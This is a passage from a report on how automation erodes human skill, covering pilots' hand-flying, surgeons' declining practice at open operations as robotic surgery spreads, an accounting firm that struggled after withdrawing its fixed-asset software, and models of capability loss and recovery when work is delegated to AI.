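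These results do not necessarily contradict Casner's, because a pilot can fly well enough to pass but lack the precision that an approach test measures. Gan and Gan point out that none of this research isolates the effect of practice. Pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, and a firmer answer would require changing some pilots' practice and testing them again later.

US rules require very little hand-flying on ordinary flights. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to include more of it in normal operations and training. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Since March 2019, pilots have had to practise hand-flying in a simulator with unreliable airspeed readings, the first problem flight 302's crew faced. To keep flying passengers, an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same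 type of aircraft within 90 days. A pilot who engages the autopilot soon after take-off and disconnects it just before landing can meet that requirement with a few minutes of hand-flying per flight. By comparison, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, though the work on those shifts may also be largely automated.

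The landing requirement gives pilots no practice with a jammed trim wheel. They can get that practice safely only in a simulator whose wheel becomes as hard to turn as the real one.

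## Robotic surgery: who can still perform the open operation

A surgical robot is a set of mechanical arms that a surgeon controls from a console. The surgeon can stop it at any moment by letting go of the controls, but someone in the room must then be able to finish the operation another way. The oldest way is open surgery, in which the surgeon makes a long cut and works directly inside the body. Airline pilots can practise a rare emergency in a simulator, but surgeons learn open surgery mostly on patients. For some operations, nearly all patients now have robotic surgery instead.

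### Operating from a console

Robotic surgery developed from keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, in which the surgeon makes several small cuts, inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide, and works with a camera and long, thin instruments. The team "docks" the robot by attaching its arms to tubes in the cuts, and the arms hold the instruments. The surgeon sits a few metres away, watches a magnified three-dimensional picture and moves a pair of hand controls. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a review of gallbladder removal, explains that the system scales the surgeon's movements and filters out tremor, and that the instruments bend like wrists. An assistant stays beside the patient to change instruments.

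Surgeons at a console cannot feel the tissue, so they judge by eye how hard they are pulling. *Open Radical Prostatectomy Is No Longer Relevant in Urologic Residency* (Su and Moul, 2021) debates what this means for training. Su, a urologist who learned open surgery before he became a pioneer of minimally invasive methods, considers robotic prostate removal a very different operation that needs different skills. If he is right, a surgeon who has done a thousand robotic operations may still be a novice at the open one.

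Chinese researchers randomly assigned 72 patients who needed a prostate or part of a kidney removed to either a local surgeon or one operating through the robot from 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away. Remote surgery was no less successful, according to HealthDay's *Telesurgery Feasible for Urological Robotic Operations* (2026). But if a patient had bled badly, the distant surgeon could not have opened the abdomen, so a hospital that uses remote surgery still needs a surgeon on site.

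### Converting to open surgery

Heavy bleeding, difficult anatomy or a fault in the robot can force the team to *convert*, or finish the operation through a long cut. If a large vessel is bleeding, the assistant tries to press on it while the surgeon leaves the console, scrubs and puts on a sterile gown. Others free the instruments from the tissue and undock the robot by detaching its arms and pulling it away from the table. The nurses bring a different set of instruments, and the anaesthetist replaces the lost blood. Curia, Taoum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic surgery in colorectal emergencies* that protocols exist for emergency undocking, but they also want hospitals to train the whole team and have enough trained people on duty at night.

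Early in an operation, the surgeon can often close the small cuts and try again another day. But once the surgeon has removed the prostate, someone has to join the bladder to the urethra before the patient can leave the table. From then on the patient, like a passenger in an aircraft, is safe only after someone has completed the remaining steps.

Conversions are uncommon in planned surgery. Mukadam and colleagues report that hospitals convert fewer than 1% of robotic gallbladder removals, compared with 2 to 3% of ordinary keyhole ones. According to UroToday, Philipp Mandel, a urologist in Frankfurt, estimated at a 2024 congress that one in 200 or 300 robotic prostate removals ends in conversion. Conversions are much more common in emergencies. In an American study of emergency bowel removal that Curia and colleagues cite, surgeons converted 11.2% of robotic operations and 25.5% of keyhole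 ones. Surgeons may have chosen the robot for patients in better condition, so the robot itself may not account for the whole difference.

These rates count conversions for any reason, so robot faults that force an open operation must be rarer. But the rates leave out faults that the team resolves by changing an instrument or by finishing with ordinary keyhole surgery. Curia and colleagues also collected 46 published cases of robotic emergency bowel surgery. Only one ended in conversion, because of a technical difficulty with a piece of bowel that had slid inside another. The conversion rate in general practice is probably higher, since most of the reports came from specialised centres and surgeons are more likely to publish successes.

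A low rate of conversion to open surgery is good for patients, but it leaves surgeons with almost no practice at converting. The operations they do convert are likely to be the difficult ones. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms.

### Prostate removal and hernia repair

Open surgery has become much less common in prostate removal. Lee, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *How Has the Average Number of Radical Prostatectomies Performed by Urologists Changed*, used an American registry covering more than 2,100 urologists. Between 2014 and 2021, the robotic share of prostate removals rose from 83% to 94.8%, while the share of surgeons who did any open ones fell from 46% to 23%. Those who still did them averaged between 2.3 and 4.7 a year. The registry includes only practices that chose to join, and the pandemic may have led older surgeons to retire sooner, but the moderator of the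 2024 debate also put the robotic share at over 90%.

In the registry, 60% of urologists removed fewer than five prostates a year by any method, and only 20% removed 15 or more. At Mandel's conversion rate, a surgeon who does 15 robotic removals a year would convert to open surgery once every 13 to 20 years. One who does five a year would convert once every 40 to 60 years, so most such surgeons would retire without ever converting. Conversions are therefore too rare to keep a surgeon practised at open surgery, and someone has to schedule open operations to do that.

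The surgeons who know the open operation best are close to retirement. Moul, one of them, wrote in 2021 that the remaining high-volume open surgeons were in their sixties. Open prostate removal flourished for only about 20 years before robotic surgery largely replaced it, so perhaps 10 to 15 graduating classes could build a career on it. In his Twitter poll, 106 of 154 respondents said that nobody on their teaching staff did more than 25 open removals a year. The poll is weak evidence because informal polls attract people who already care about the question, but its result agrees with the registry.

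Open surgery has declined less in groin hernia repair. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* (Dallal, Tannouri and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,313 repairs by 137 surgeons in one American hospital group.

| Method | Share in 2017 | Share in 2024 | Supplies per operation | Time in operating room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 63.2% | 29.2% | $567 | 119 min |
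| Keyhole without a robot | 28.1% | Under 5% | $1,741 | 120 min |
| Robotic | 8.7% | 66.0% | $1,527 | 142 min |

Robotic repair must have replaced many open operations as well as ordinary keyhole ones, because open repair's share fell by 34 percentage points and keyhole repair's by at most 28. Dallal and colleagues conclude instead that the robot mostly replaced keyhole surgery. Keyhole repair did come closest to disappearing, and the number of surgeons who performed it fell from 22 in 2017 to 12 in 2025.

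Open repair survived partly because it is cheap and partly because some patients need it. Patients who had open repairs were older on average and more often had a strangulated hernia, in which trapped bowel loses its blood supply. Over the nine years of the study, 47 surgeons did only open repairs and 35 used only the robot. A surgeon who used only the robot may still remember how to do an open repair, and one who doesn't can call a colleague, as long as the department has enough open surgeons on duty. Some of the 47 may have retired early in the study, however, which would leave the group with fewer open surgeons now.

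### Returning to open surgery for cervical cancer

Surgeons have already had to return to open radical hysterectomy, which many of them had given up. The operation removes the womb, the cervix and the tissue around them, and is a standard treatment for early cervical cancer. Surgeons began to do it by keyhole methods in the early 1990s and later with robots. Studies of past patients suggested that these methods, together called minimally invasive surgery, treated the cancer as well as open surgery did.

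The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial tested this by randomly assigning women to minimally invasive or open surgery. Its researchers expected to show that minimally invasive surgery was no worse. They began in 2008 and planned to enrol 740 women. In June 2017 the trial's safety committee noticed a worrying difference between the groups and asked the researchers to stop enrolling, without telling them which group was doing worse. A second analysis that October confirmed the difference, and the committee ended enrolment for good. By then 631 women at 33 centres had joined, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*. The table combines the 2018 results, from *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer*, with the final analysis, from Houston Methodist's *Pivotal Cervical Cancer Study Finds Open Surgery Superior to Minimally Invasive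 Techniques*.

| | Open | Minimally invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 312 | 319 (269 keyhole, 50 robotic) |
| Alive after 3 years (2018) | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Free of disease after 4.5 years (2018) | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| Alive after 4.5 years (final) | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| Free of disease after 4.5 years (final) | 96% | 85% |

In 2018 the researchers estimated that women in the minimally invasive group were dying at six times the rate of women in the open-surgery group. So few women had died that the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.8 to 20, and the final analysis put it at about three. The 2018 estimate of the gap in disease-free survival was more certain, at 10.6 percentage points with a likely range of 4.7 to 16.4.

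In a 2018 interview with The Cancer Letter (*Ramirez*), Pedro Ramirez, who led the trial, explained why earlier studies had missed this. Most hospitals that took up minimally invasive surgery largely stopped doing open surgery, so researchers had to compare recent patients with those of a decade before. The earlier patients had larger tumours, poorer scans and less effective treatment after surgery. Recent patients should therefore have done much better, but they did only as well, and few people asked why. A hospital that gives up the older method no longer has the patients it needs for a fair comparison, so a fault in the new method is harder to find.

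Nobody knows for certain why the cancer returned more often. Tumours on the cervix can be exposed to the abdominal cavity during minimally invasive surgery, and the gas used to inflate the abdomen may help loose cells settle there. Surgeons also move the womb with an instrument that passes through the cervix and may dislodge tumour cells. In a Korean study that Ramirez describes, cancer returned in 16% of patients when surgeons did the whole operation by keyhole, and in 5% when they detached the womb through the vagina, which exposes the tumour less. It was a study of past patients, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

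Surgeons quickly returned to open surgery. Ramirez's own hospital, MD Anderson in Texas, stopped offering the minimally invasive operation, and the main American guidelines changed. In 2026, open surgery was again the preferred treatment, according to *Laparoscopic Lymph Node Assessment Prior to Open Radical Hysterectomy*. The return was also easier on patients than some surgeons had feared. Patients once spent four or five days in hospital after open surgery, but Ramirez reported that, with better care around the operation, they were generally going home after one.

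Surgeons could return to open surgery because it had never disappeared. Ramirez put the minimally invasive share in the United States at 56 to 60% before the trial, and Houston Methodist puts it at nearly 75%. To take over every case, open surgeons had to do about 2.5 to four times as many operations as before, and many of the colleagues who had switched to minimally invasive surgery had learned the open method first. No trial has given prostate surgeons a similar reason to go back. If they had to, the surgeons in Lee's registry would need to do about 19 times as many open prostate removals as they did in 2021, when three-quarters of them did none.

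Open surgery may not remain the preferred method. NEJM Journal Watch reports that robotic and keyhole operations had similar results in the LACC trial, but only 50 women had robotic surgery, too few to settle the matter. In the RACC trial, European surgeons are comparing robotic with open surgery and avoiding the womb-moving instrument. touchONCOLOGY's *ESGO26* (2026) reports complications during 5.7% of robotic operations and 10.0% of open ones. About a third of patients in each group had a complication within 30 days of surgery. Origo's *Valóban jobban járnak a betegek a robotműtéttel?* (2026) explains that the difference during surgery came mainly from less serious events, and that the more important result, survival without a return of the cancer, is still pending. Leitao and Walker's *ROCC/GOG-3043* (2025) describes an American trial that will compare disease-free survival after three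 years. If both trials favour robotic surgery, hospitals will have good reason to move patients back to it, and surgeons will again get less practice at the open operation.

### What trainees learn

An operation can return to guidelines faster than training programmes can produce surgeons to perform it. *National Trends in Radical Hysterectomy at Gynecologic Oncology Fellowship Training Programs* (Hoffman, Chi and colleagues, 2026) counted the radical hysterectomies that American cancer surgeons had taken part in by the end of their specialist training. The median fell from 17 among 2020 graduates to 13 among 2025 graduates. The least experienced tenth had logged six or fewer, below the new national minimum of 10.

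The robot is not the main cause of this decline. Hoffman and colleagues attribute much of it to fewer women getting cervical cancer and to trials showing that some patients with low-risk tumours do well after a smaller operation. The number of graduates also rose from 64 to 83, which may have left fewer operations for each. Multiplying each year's median by its number of graduates gives almost the same result, 1,088 and 1,079. Medians don't give a true total, but more trainees may well be sharing about the same number of operations. The figures also combine open and minimally invasive operations, though current guidelines should mean that most are open.

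Surgeons may also lose the skill after training. Hoffman and colleagues cite a national analysis in which the average American gynaecological cancer surgeon performed 4.5 radical hysterectomies a year in 2004 and 1.5 in 2020. A surgeon who does so few will struggle to stay good at the operation, whatever the method.

The effect of minimally invasive surgery is easier to see in ordinary hysterectomy, which gynaecologists learn earlier. Ruhotina, Cai and Burns (2026), in *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents*, found that the average trainee who graduated in 2024 had done 116 hysterectomies, the same as in 2018. But the average number of open abdominal hysterectomies fell from 42.5 to 27.5, while keyhole ones, including robotic, rose from 49.7 to 69.8. A graduate with 25 open hysterectomies was in the middle of the class of 2024 but would have been in the bottom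 tenth of the class of 2018. Graduates of these classes will in time teach new trainees, so the skill of open hysterectomy can be lost without anyone deciding to drop it.

### Whether trainees still need open surgery

Surgeons who want to keep open training point first to patients a robot can't help. At the 2024 debate, the moderator described a 25-year-old man with testicular cancer whose tumour had grown so far that surgeons had to replace the two largest blood vessels in the abdomen, which required open surgery. While Moul was writing his side of the earlier debate, a hospital called him in to repair a ruptured bladder. His senior trainee, who had just spent four months with him, was comfortable with the approach because it is the same as for an open prostate removal.

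They also argue that open surgery makes better robotic surgeons. John Davis, a urologist at MD Anderson, cited a study in which new surgeons took a test of robotic skills, spent a year training in open and keyhole surgery, and then did much better when they retook it. He also cited a review in which surgeons with open training learned the robot faster. But a year of any surgical training might improve a beginner's score, and people who have already learned one kind of surgery would probably learn another faster. Moul himself admits he has no objective evidence that open prostate surgery makes a better urologist.

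Su argues that trainees need good robotic teaching most of all, because they will do robotic surgery for the rest of their careers. He thinks brain imaging and studies of eye and hand movements suggest that simulator practice may help them more than watching an open operation would. They can learn the anatomy from other open operations, such as bladder removal. Mandel adds that robotic patients lose less blood and leave hospital sooner, and that there are too few open cases to train everyone. This last objection is hard to answer, because if a department does ten open prostate removals a year and divides them among five trainees, each gets two, which is far too few to become good at the operation.

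But Mandel conceded that each department might be wise to keep one experienced open surgeon for emergencies. One person can't be on call every night, and someone has to train that surgeon's successor. Departments also can't rely indefinitely on other open operations to give surgeons experience, because those are moving to the robot too. At the moderator's hospital, surgeons now do fewer than 15% of partial kidney removals by open surgery.

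The two sides disagree less than it seems, because open training serves two purposes that require different amounts of practice. Any surgeon who uses a robot should be able to open an abdomen quickly, find the bleeding and stop it, and can learn this from many kinds of open surgery. Far fewer surgeons need to be able to perform a whole open prostate removal with good results, but those few need to perform it regularly. Giving every trainee two open prostate removals serves neither purpose well.

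### A patient who refuses the robot

A competent adult can generally refuse any operation, including a robotic one, but refusing does not make another method available. A surgeon who last did an open prostate removal ten years ago has no duty to attempt one on request, and a patient would be unwise to insist.

Lee's registry allows a rough estimate of how often a patient would find no alternative nearby. The estimate assumes that each local surgeon who removes prostates has the average chance of offering the open operation (46% in 2014 and 23% in 2021), independently of the others.

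| Surgeons in the area | Chance that none offers open surgery, 2014 | Chance that none offers open surgery, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 3 | 16% | 46% |
| 5 | 5% | 27% |

The true chances in areas with several surgeons are probably higher, because surgeons at the same hospital tend to train together and use the same equipment. In the table, a surgeon who does one open removal a year also counts as an alternative. Lee and colleagues note that patients of more experienced surgeons live longer and have fewer complications, so a patient who refuses the robot and accepts an open surgeon who is out of practice may be worse off.

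Someone with prostate cancer who refuses robotic surgery may be able to have radiotherapy, or regular monitoring if the tumour is slow-growing. Others can travel to a hospital that still does the open operation, if they have the money and are fit enough. A patient with a strangulated hernia has no time to travel, so in an emergency the right to refuse robotic surgery helps only if a surgeon on duty can do the open operation.

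Patients have a legal right to refuse, but they also need to know that they have a reason to. Some women referred to the LACC trial did not want to risk an open operation because the referring doctors had told them that minimally invasive surgery was better. Five years after the guidelines changed, Ramirez was still seeing patients who had received the same advice and whose cancer had since spread.

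Each patient who chooses the robot leaves surgeons one fewer open operation to practise on, so later patients may lose that option even if every choice was reasonable. Still, it would be unfair to press someone into a worse operation just to keep a surgeon in practice. A hospital that offers only the robot can at least tell patients so before they consent, name the nearest surgeon who regularly does the open operation, and help them get there. It should also be able to tell them who would take over if the robot failed, and when that person last did the open operation.

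### Keeping the skill

American training authorities have set a minimum of 10 radical hysterectomies per trainee from the 2025–26 academic year, though they will not enforce it until they have reviewed the figures for 2027 graduates. They have also raised the minimum for open abdominal hysterectomy from 15 to 20, a number that more than 30% of the class of 2024 would not have reached. Minimums give programmes a reason to send trainees to hospitals with more patients who need these operations, but they can't increase the total number of such patients.

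It is also weak evidence of competence. Hoffman and colleagues note that surgeons need about 50 cases to master ordinary keyhole hysterectomy. If radical hysterectomy took as many cases to learn, 83 graduates a year would need 4,150 operations between them, but Ramirez put the national total at 1,500 to 1,700 a year. Even the minimum of 10 would take up about half of that total, unless trainees shared operations. Hoffman and colleagues would rather have experienced surgeons watch trainees operate and certify those who can do the operation. This is more informative than a count, but it requires enough experienced surgeons.

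Simulation can supply some of the missing practice. Keyhole surgery has standard courses in basic skills, and Ruhotina and colleagues suggest similar ones for open surgery. Trainees can practise on models, animals or donated bodies. Simulation may be most useful for rehearsing an emergency conversion with the whole team and a dummy on the table, because many of the steps involve moving equipment in the right order. Donated bodies have no blood pressure, so they are much better for learning anatomy than for learning to control a torn vein.

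Regional centres deal with the shortage of cases most directly. If 50 American hospitals did all the country's radical hysterectomies, each would do more than 30 a year, enough to keep two or three surgeons in practice and train others. The same could work for open prostate removal, for which special fellowships had been proposed but, as far as Moul knew in 2021, not set up. Patients would have to travel further, and Lee and colleagues warn about reduced access. A regional centre also can't help a patient who is already bleeding in an operating room 200 kilometres away, so local hospitals still need surgeons who can open the patient and stop the bleeding, even if a specialist completes the operation later.

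Emergency work gives those local surgeons some of their practice. Most hospitals with a robot reserve it for planned daytime operations, so emergency patients usually have keyhole or open surgery without it. Curia and colleagues want hospitals to extend robotic surgery to emergencies and staff it at night, and they cite a national plan for 90% of minimally invasive abdominal surgery to be robotic by 2035. Patients might benefit if fairer comparisons confirm the lower conversion rate. But surgeons would lose much of the practice they now get when the robot is unavailable, and hospitals would have to replace that practice with planned open cases or paid training time.

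## An accounting firm that switched its automation off

This case concerns office software, not a robot. The report includes it because researchers could observe what happened when an employer took the automation away, which is rare. Hospitals, for example, don't withdraw surgical robots for two years to test which surgeons can still perform open operations.

### The firm and its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies an international accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, under the pseudonym AccComp. An earlier paper on the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), places the firm in Finland. One of the firm's departments keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies that own a lot of expensive equipment.

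When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Finnish companies may depreciate a machine by one amount in their accounts and another on their tax return. If a company writes off €20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts this year but only €15,000 for tax, someone has to carry the other €5,000 forward, along with similar amounts for every other asset. Otherwise the gap grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it, and they are legally responsible for the results.

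In 2008 AccComp bought a program to do most of this. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The program then calculated the figures for the accounts and for tax, filled in forms identical to the tax office's own, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. AccComp also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside training and shared it with the rest of the team.

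In 2015 senior managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a single new system, to make the firm's software more uniform. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. (The 2018 paper says AccComp had used the program for over a decade. The later paper, which draws on more interviews, says seven years.)

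The researchers learned of this by accident. In November 2016 they began interviewing staff about automation in general, and three experienced accountants told them they were struggling with fixed assets. By 2020 the team had done 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers, the program's vendor and an official of the national accounting association.

### What the accountants could no longer do

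The accountants did not know everything the program had done, so they could not list what the new system needed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that AccComp left out a function someone had described as a luxury. That function allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. Nobody made those allocations for two years, and one accountant said, "We kind of did not even know it."

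Clients and the tax agency noticed before the accountants did that the balance sheets did not match, and they asked why. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. The firm had to call in consultants from the vendor of the program it had just dropped. They traced the missing allocations and produced correct tax reports, which one accountant said saved AccComp from sanctions. The study gives no figure for any client's losses.

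Some of the accountants had lost a skill that others had never learned. One had been at the firm for 15 years and had done the work by hand before 2008. Two others, who had joined at about the time the program arrived, could handle ordinary depreciation but had never needed to learn the difficult parts. All of them were qualified accountants responsible for clients' records, and a manager could not have told from the staff list that they lacked the skill.

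### How the firm recovered

The accountants could still open old client files in the program's offline version. They copied the program's tax form into Excel and worked backwards from the results to the method, which was enough for the simpler cases. They also read the manual and the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp ran workshops on example cases, sent staff on Chamber of Commerce courses, made attendance compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant, who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping, was unhappy that she now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

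AccComp still tried to automate the more repetitive steps in the new system, but it now expected each team to have the necessary knowledge instead of relying on one expert. Its accounting manager told the researchers that profit margins were thin and that manual work on fixed assets used up almost all of the profit. Letting some of the skill go may therefore have been a reasonable way to save money. The mistake was to remove the program without first finding out what it did and who could do the work by hand.

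Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls the shortage of skill that remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system "capability debris". He cites the 2018 study as evidence and proposes a checklist for the period after withdrawal that covers, for example, who is responsible for correcting errors. At AccComp, a checklist would have been most useful before the withdrawal, while people could still watch the program working.

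### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened with a diagram of causes that feed back on one another. It starts with tedious, difficult work. Accountants can make this work easier by practising until they are quick at it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. The researchers compare this with a tired person who can either sleep better or drink coffee. Coffee does no harm in itself, but someone who relies on it may never fix their sleep.

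At AccComp, reliance on the program then strengthened itself:

1. The program did the work well, so the accountants relied on it.
2. Nothing went wrong, so they stopped worrying about it.
3. They paid less attention to what the program was doing, to changes in the law, and to the reports it produced.
4. Their skills faded, or never developed.
5. The work became harder to do by hand, which made the program more attractive.

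The interviews support the third step. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One admitted to not paying attention during training on new tax rules, because the vendor would build the changes into the software. Another pasted the program's suggested answers into her replies to the tax office. The accountants also submitted the program's reports without checking them, although checking was their job.

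Managers went through a similar process. Because the program saved time and so improved the department's performance, they saw no reason to insist on training. They required only the key user to train and never tested anyone's skill. With less pressure to practise, the accountants relied on the program even more.

The evidence is weakest for the last step. While the program was running, the accountants did no manual work, so they did not feel it getting harder. After the switch they pleaded to have the automatic functions back, which fits the diagram. But fixed-asset work had been a burden before 2008, which is why AccComp bought the program, so they might have pleaded just as hard even if they had kept their skills.

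### Why nobody noticed

A skilled accountant and an unskilled one produced the same tax report, because the program did the difficult part for both. The usual signs of trouble became rarer, since the program eliminated once-frequent errors and the tax office asked fewer questions. "There was no danger, because [it] worked," one accountant said. The unused explanations may have made matters worse, because people assumed they could look something up if they needed to.

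After the switch, the head of the department asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report. The answer surprised even the head, who knew fixed-asset accounting well. Asking the same question in 2012 would have revealed the problem while the program was still available to learn from.

### What one case cannot show

Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested them in 2008 or 2015, so the size of the loss is unknown. The key user's departure and an unsuitable new system would have caused trouble even in a team that had kept its skills. Other professional accountants found the researchers' diagram understandable and useful, but this did not test whether it is correct. The 2018 paper proposes a better test, which would compare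 several firms that used the same program, some of which later dropped it.

The interviews also can't show how quickly skills fade or how much practice would have preserved them. Two papers from 2026 approach these questions with mathematics.

### A model with a threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population that can either do its work itself or delegate it to AI. In their model *H* is human capability (not harm, as in the stopping rule given earlier), *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, and *K* is the capability of the AI. All three run from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to

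d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning. People learn at a speed set by *α*, faster if they already have some skill, more slowly as they near mastery, and only from the tasks they still do themselves. The small number *ε* lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, at a speed set by *β*. Delegation changes according to

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

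People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when other people delegate more. *D̄* is the average level of delegation, and *γ* and *δ* set the strength of the two effects.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these rules and some random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.162 when *K* was 0.90, and at 0.045 when *K* was 0.95. They therefore put the threshold near 0.85, though it moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 as they changed the settings. Without random variation, the equations have no threshold near 0.85, and a fully skilled population that delegates nothing remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

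They also simulated a rule that people must do some tasks without AI. At *K* = 0.9, capability ended at 0.159 without the rule and at 0.305 when people did 20% of tasks unaided. This is a 92% improvement, but it does not preserve "the majority of human capability", contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction. It is also below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, which the simulation reached only when people did 40% of tasks unaided.

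The model is only loosely tied to real data. The researchers set the forgetting rate from four published studies, using one observed decline from each, but a single number can always be adjusted to match a single observation. They also fitted the learning equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but they accept that it cannot show that the internet caused the decline.

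### How long recovery would take

The model can be used to estimate how long people would need to recover if someone switched the AI off. Delegation is then zero, the forgetting term disappears, and the first equation can be solved exactly. The time needed to go from capability *H*₀ to *H*₁ is

*t* = ln[(*H*₁ + *ε*)(1 − *H*₀) / ((1 − *H*₁)(*H*₀ + *ε*))] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)].

With the paper's values, *α* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, a population with no skill needs about 92 time steps to get back to half of full capability. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.51 / 0.005 = 102, and dividing its logarithm, about 4.62, by 0.0505 gives the number of steps. The table repeats the calculation for the two simulated populations, treating each as one average person.

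| Capability when the AI is switched off | Steps to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92 |
| 0.159 (no compulsory practice) | 32 |
| 0.305 (20% of tasks without AI) | 16 |

On these figures, a 20% rule would halve the time a population has to struggle through, and that is a better reason to adopt it than the capability it preserves.

The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps for the first row. That number is 1 / (*αε*), which doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 steps, close to what the equation produces for a population that starts with 1% of full capability.

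The difference matters because Park and colleagues conclude that dependence is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their equation does not support this. They do not specify how long a time step is, but if it is a week, recovering from no skill to half takes less than two years, and if it is a month, less than eight. If it is a year, the same recovery takes most of a century, but people would still have about 74% of their skill after a decade of complete delegation, so they would not be starting from nothing. In the model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating while the AI is available, and they always recover once it is gone.

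Outside help speeds recovery. Park and colleagues suggest that courses, manuals and apprenticeships can keep *ε* above about 0.10. At exactly 0.10, recovery from nothing to half takes 45 steps instead of 92. AccComp had such help from consultants and courses.

### When losing the skill is the cheaper choice

AccComp lost its skills because nobody was paying attention. Gan and Gan, whose review of pilots' skills appeared earlier, show that an organisation might knowingly let its skills decline. In their model, an automatic checker and human staff both look for errors, and the checker sometimes fails. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch while it is working, so training them brings less benefit. The organisation weighs that against the errors it will miss when the checker fails, and chooses the cheapest combination of checker and staff training.

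| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught after 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker does best on average, missing 8.8% of errors over a long period, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. But during outages it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. A company checking ordinary invoices might accept that trade-off, but one checking a power station's software should not, because a single missed error could outweigh years of better averages.

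Gan and Gan therefore consider a minimum standard that staff always be able to catch at least half the errors unaided. This would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strong checker, but not for the others, which already meet the standard. Staff can also treat more work as suspicious during an outage. If staff at the organisation with the strong checker wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. An accounting firm could do this by holding back more tax returns for a second look, which would delay them.

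Training that begins after the checker fails comes too late to help with the first decisions. In one example, a team loses 10% of its capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To meet its requirement throughout, the team must start with about 1.37 times (1 / 0.9³) the capability it needs.

These results assume that human skill and the checker are substitutes. Some tools make an expert more useful, and the conclusion may not hold for them. Gan and Gan also chose the costs and rates for illustration. The strongest measurement they cite comes from medicine, where hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. That study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so less effort or a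 different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| AccComp's staff missed a necessary step for two years | Interviews |
| Doctors found fewer adenomas unaided after AI arrived | Measurement, without random assignment |
| Skill collapses when AI capability passes about 0.85 | Simulation |
| Doing 20% of tasks without AI nearly doubles the remaining skill | Simulation |
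| A better checker reduces the incentive to keep staff skilled | Proof, if skill and checker are substitutes |
| A strong checker leaves staff catching 21.5% of errors | Simulation with illustrative numbers |

Employers could collect better evidence of skill loss themselves. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that someone has already verified, then asking staff to find them with the software switched off. A test with 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones would detect a large loss of skill, but not the small loss that occurs in a single period. AccComp could have run such a test in any year between 2008 and 2015.

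### Whether a whole society could switch AI off

A government could keep the legal right to switch off AI and still never be able to use that right. Under the stopping rule given earlier, stopping a machine is not justified, however likely the harm is, if stopping it would do as much damage as the harm. A society reaches that point if only AI can run its payments, hospitals and food deliveries.

AccComp's recovery suggests how this could happen even if any single firm could recover. Its accountants relearned a good deal themselves, but for the hardest cases they paid the vendor's consultants, who still had the skill. If every accounting firm in the country had switched off its software in the same month, there would have been far too few consultants. If the consultants had also been relying on AI, there might have been none with the skill. A firm that lets a skill lapse because it can hire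 help therefore depends on other firms keeping theirs.

Competition pushes firms in that direction. With margins as thin as AccComp's, a firm that keeps a fifth of its work free of AI may lose clients to one that does not. A practice requirement would probably have to apply to every firm, just as the rules on minimum shifts apply to all reactor operators.

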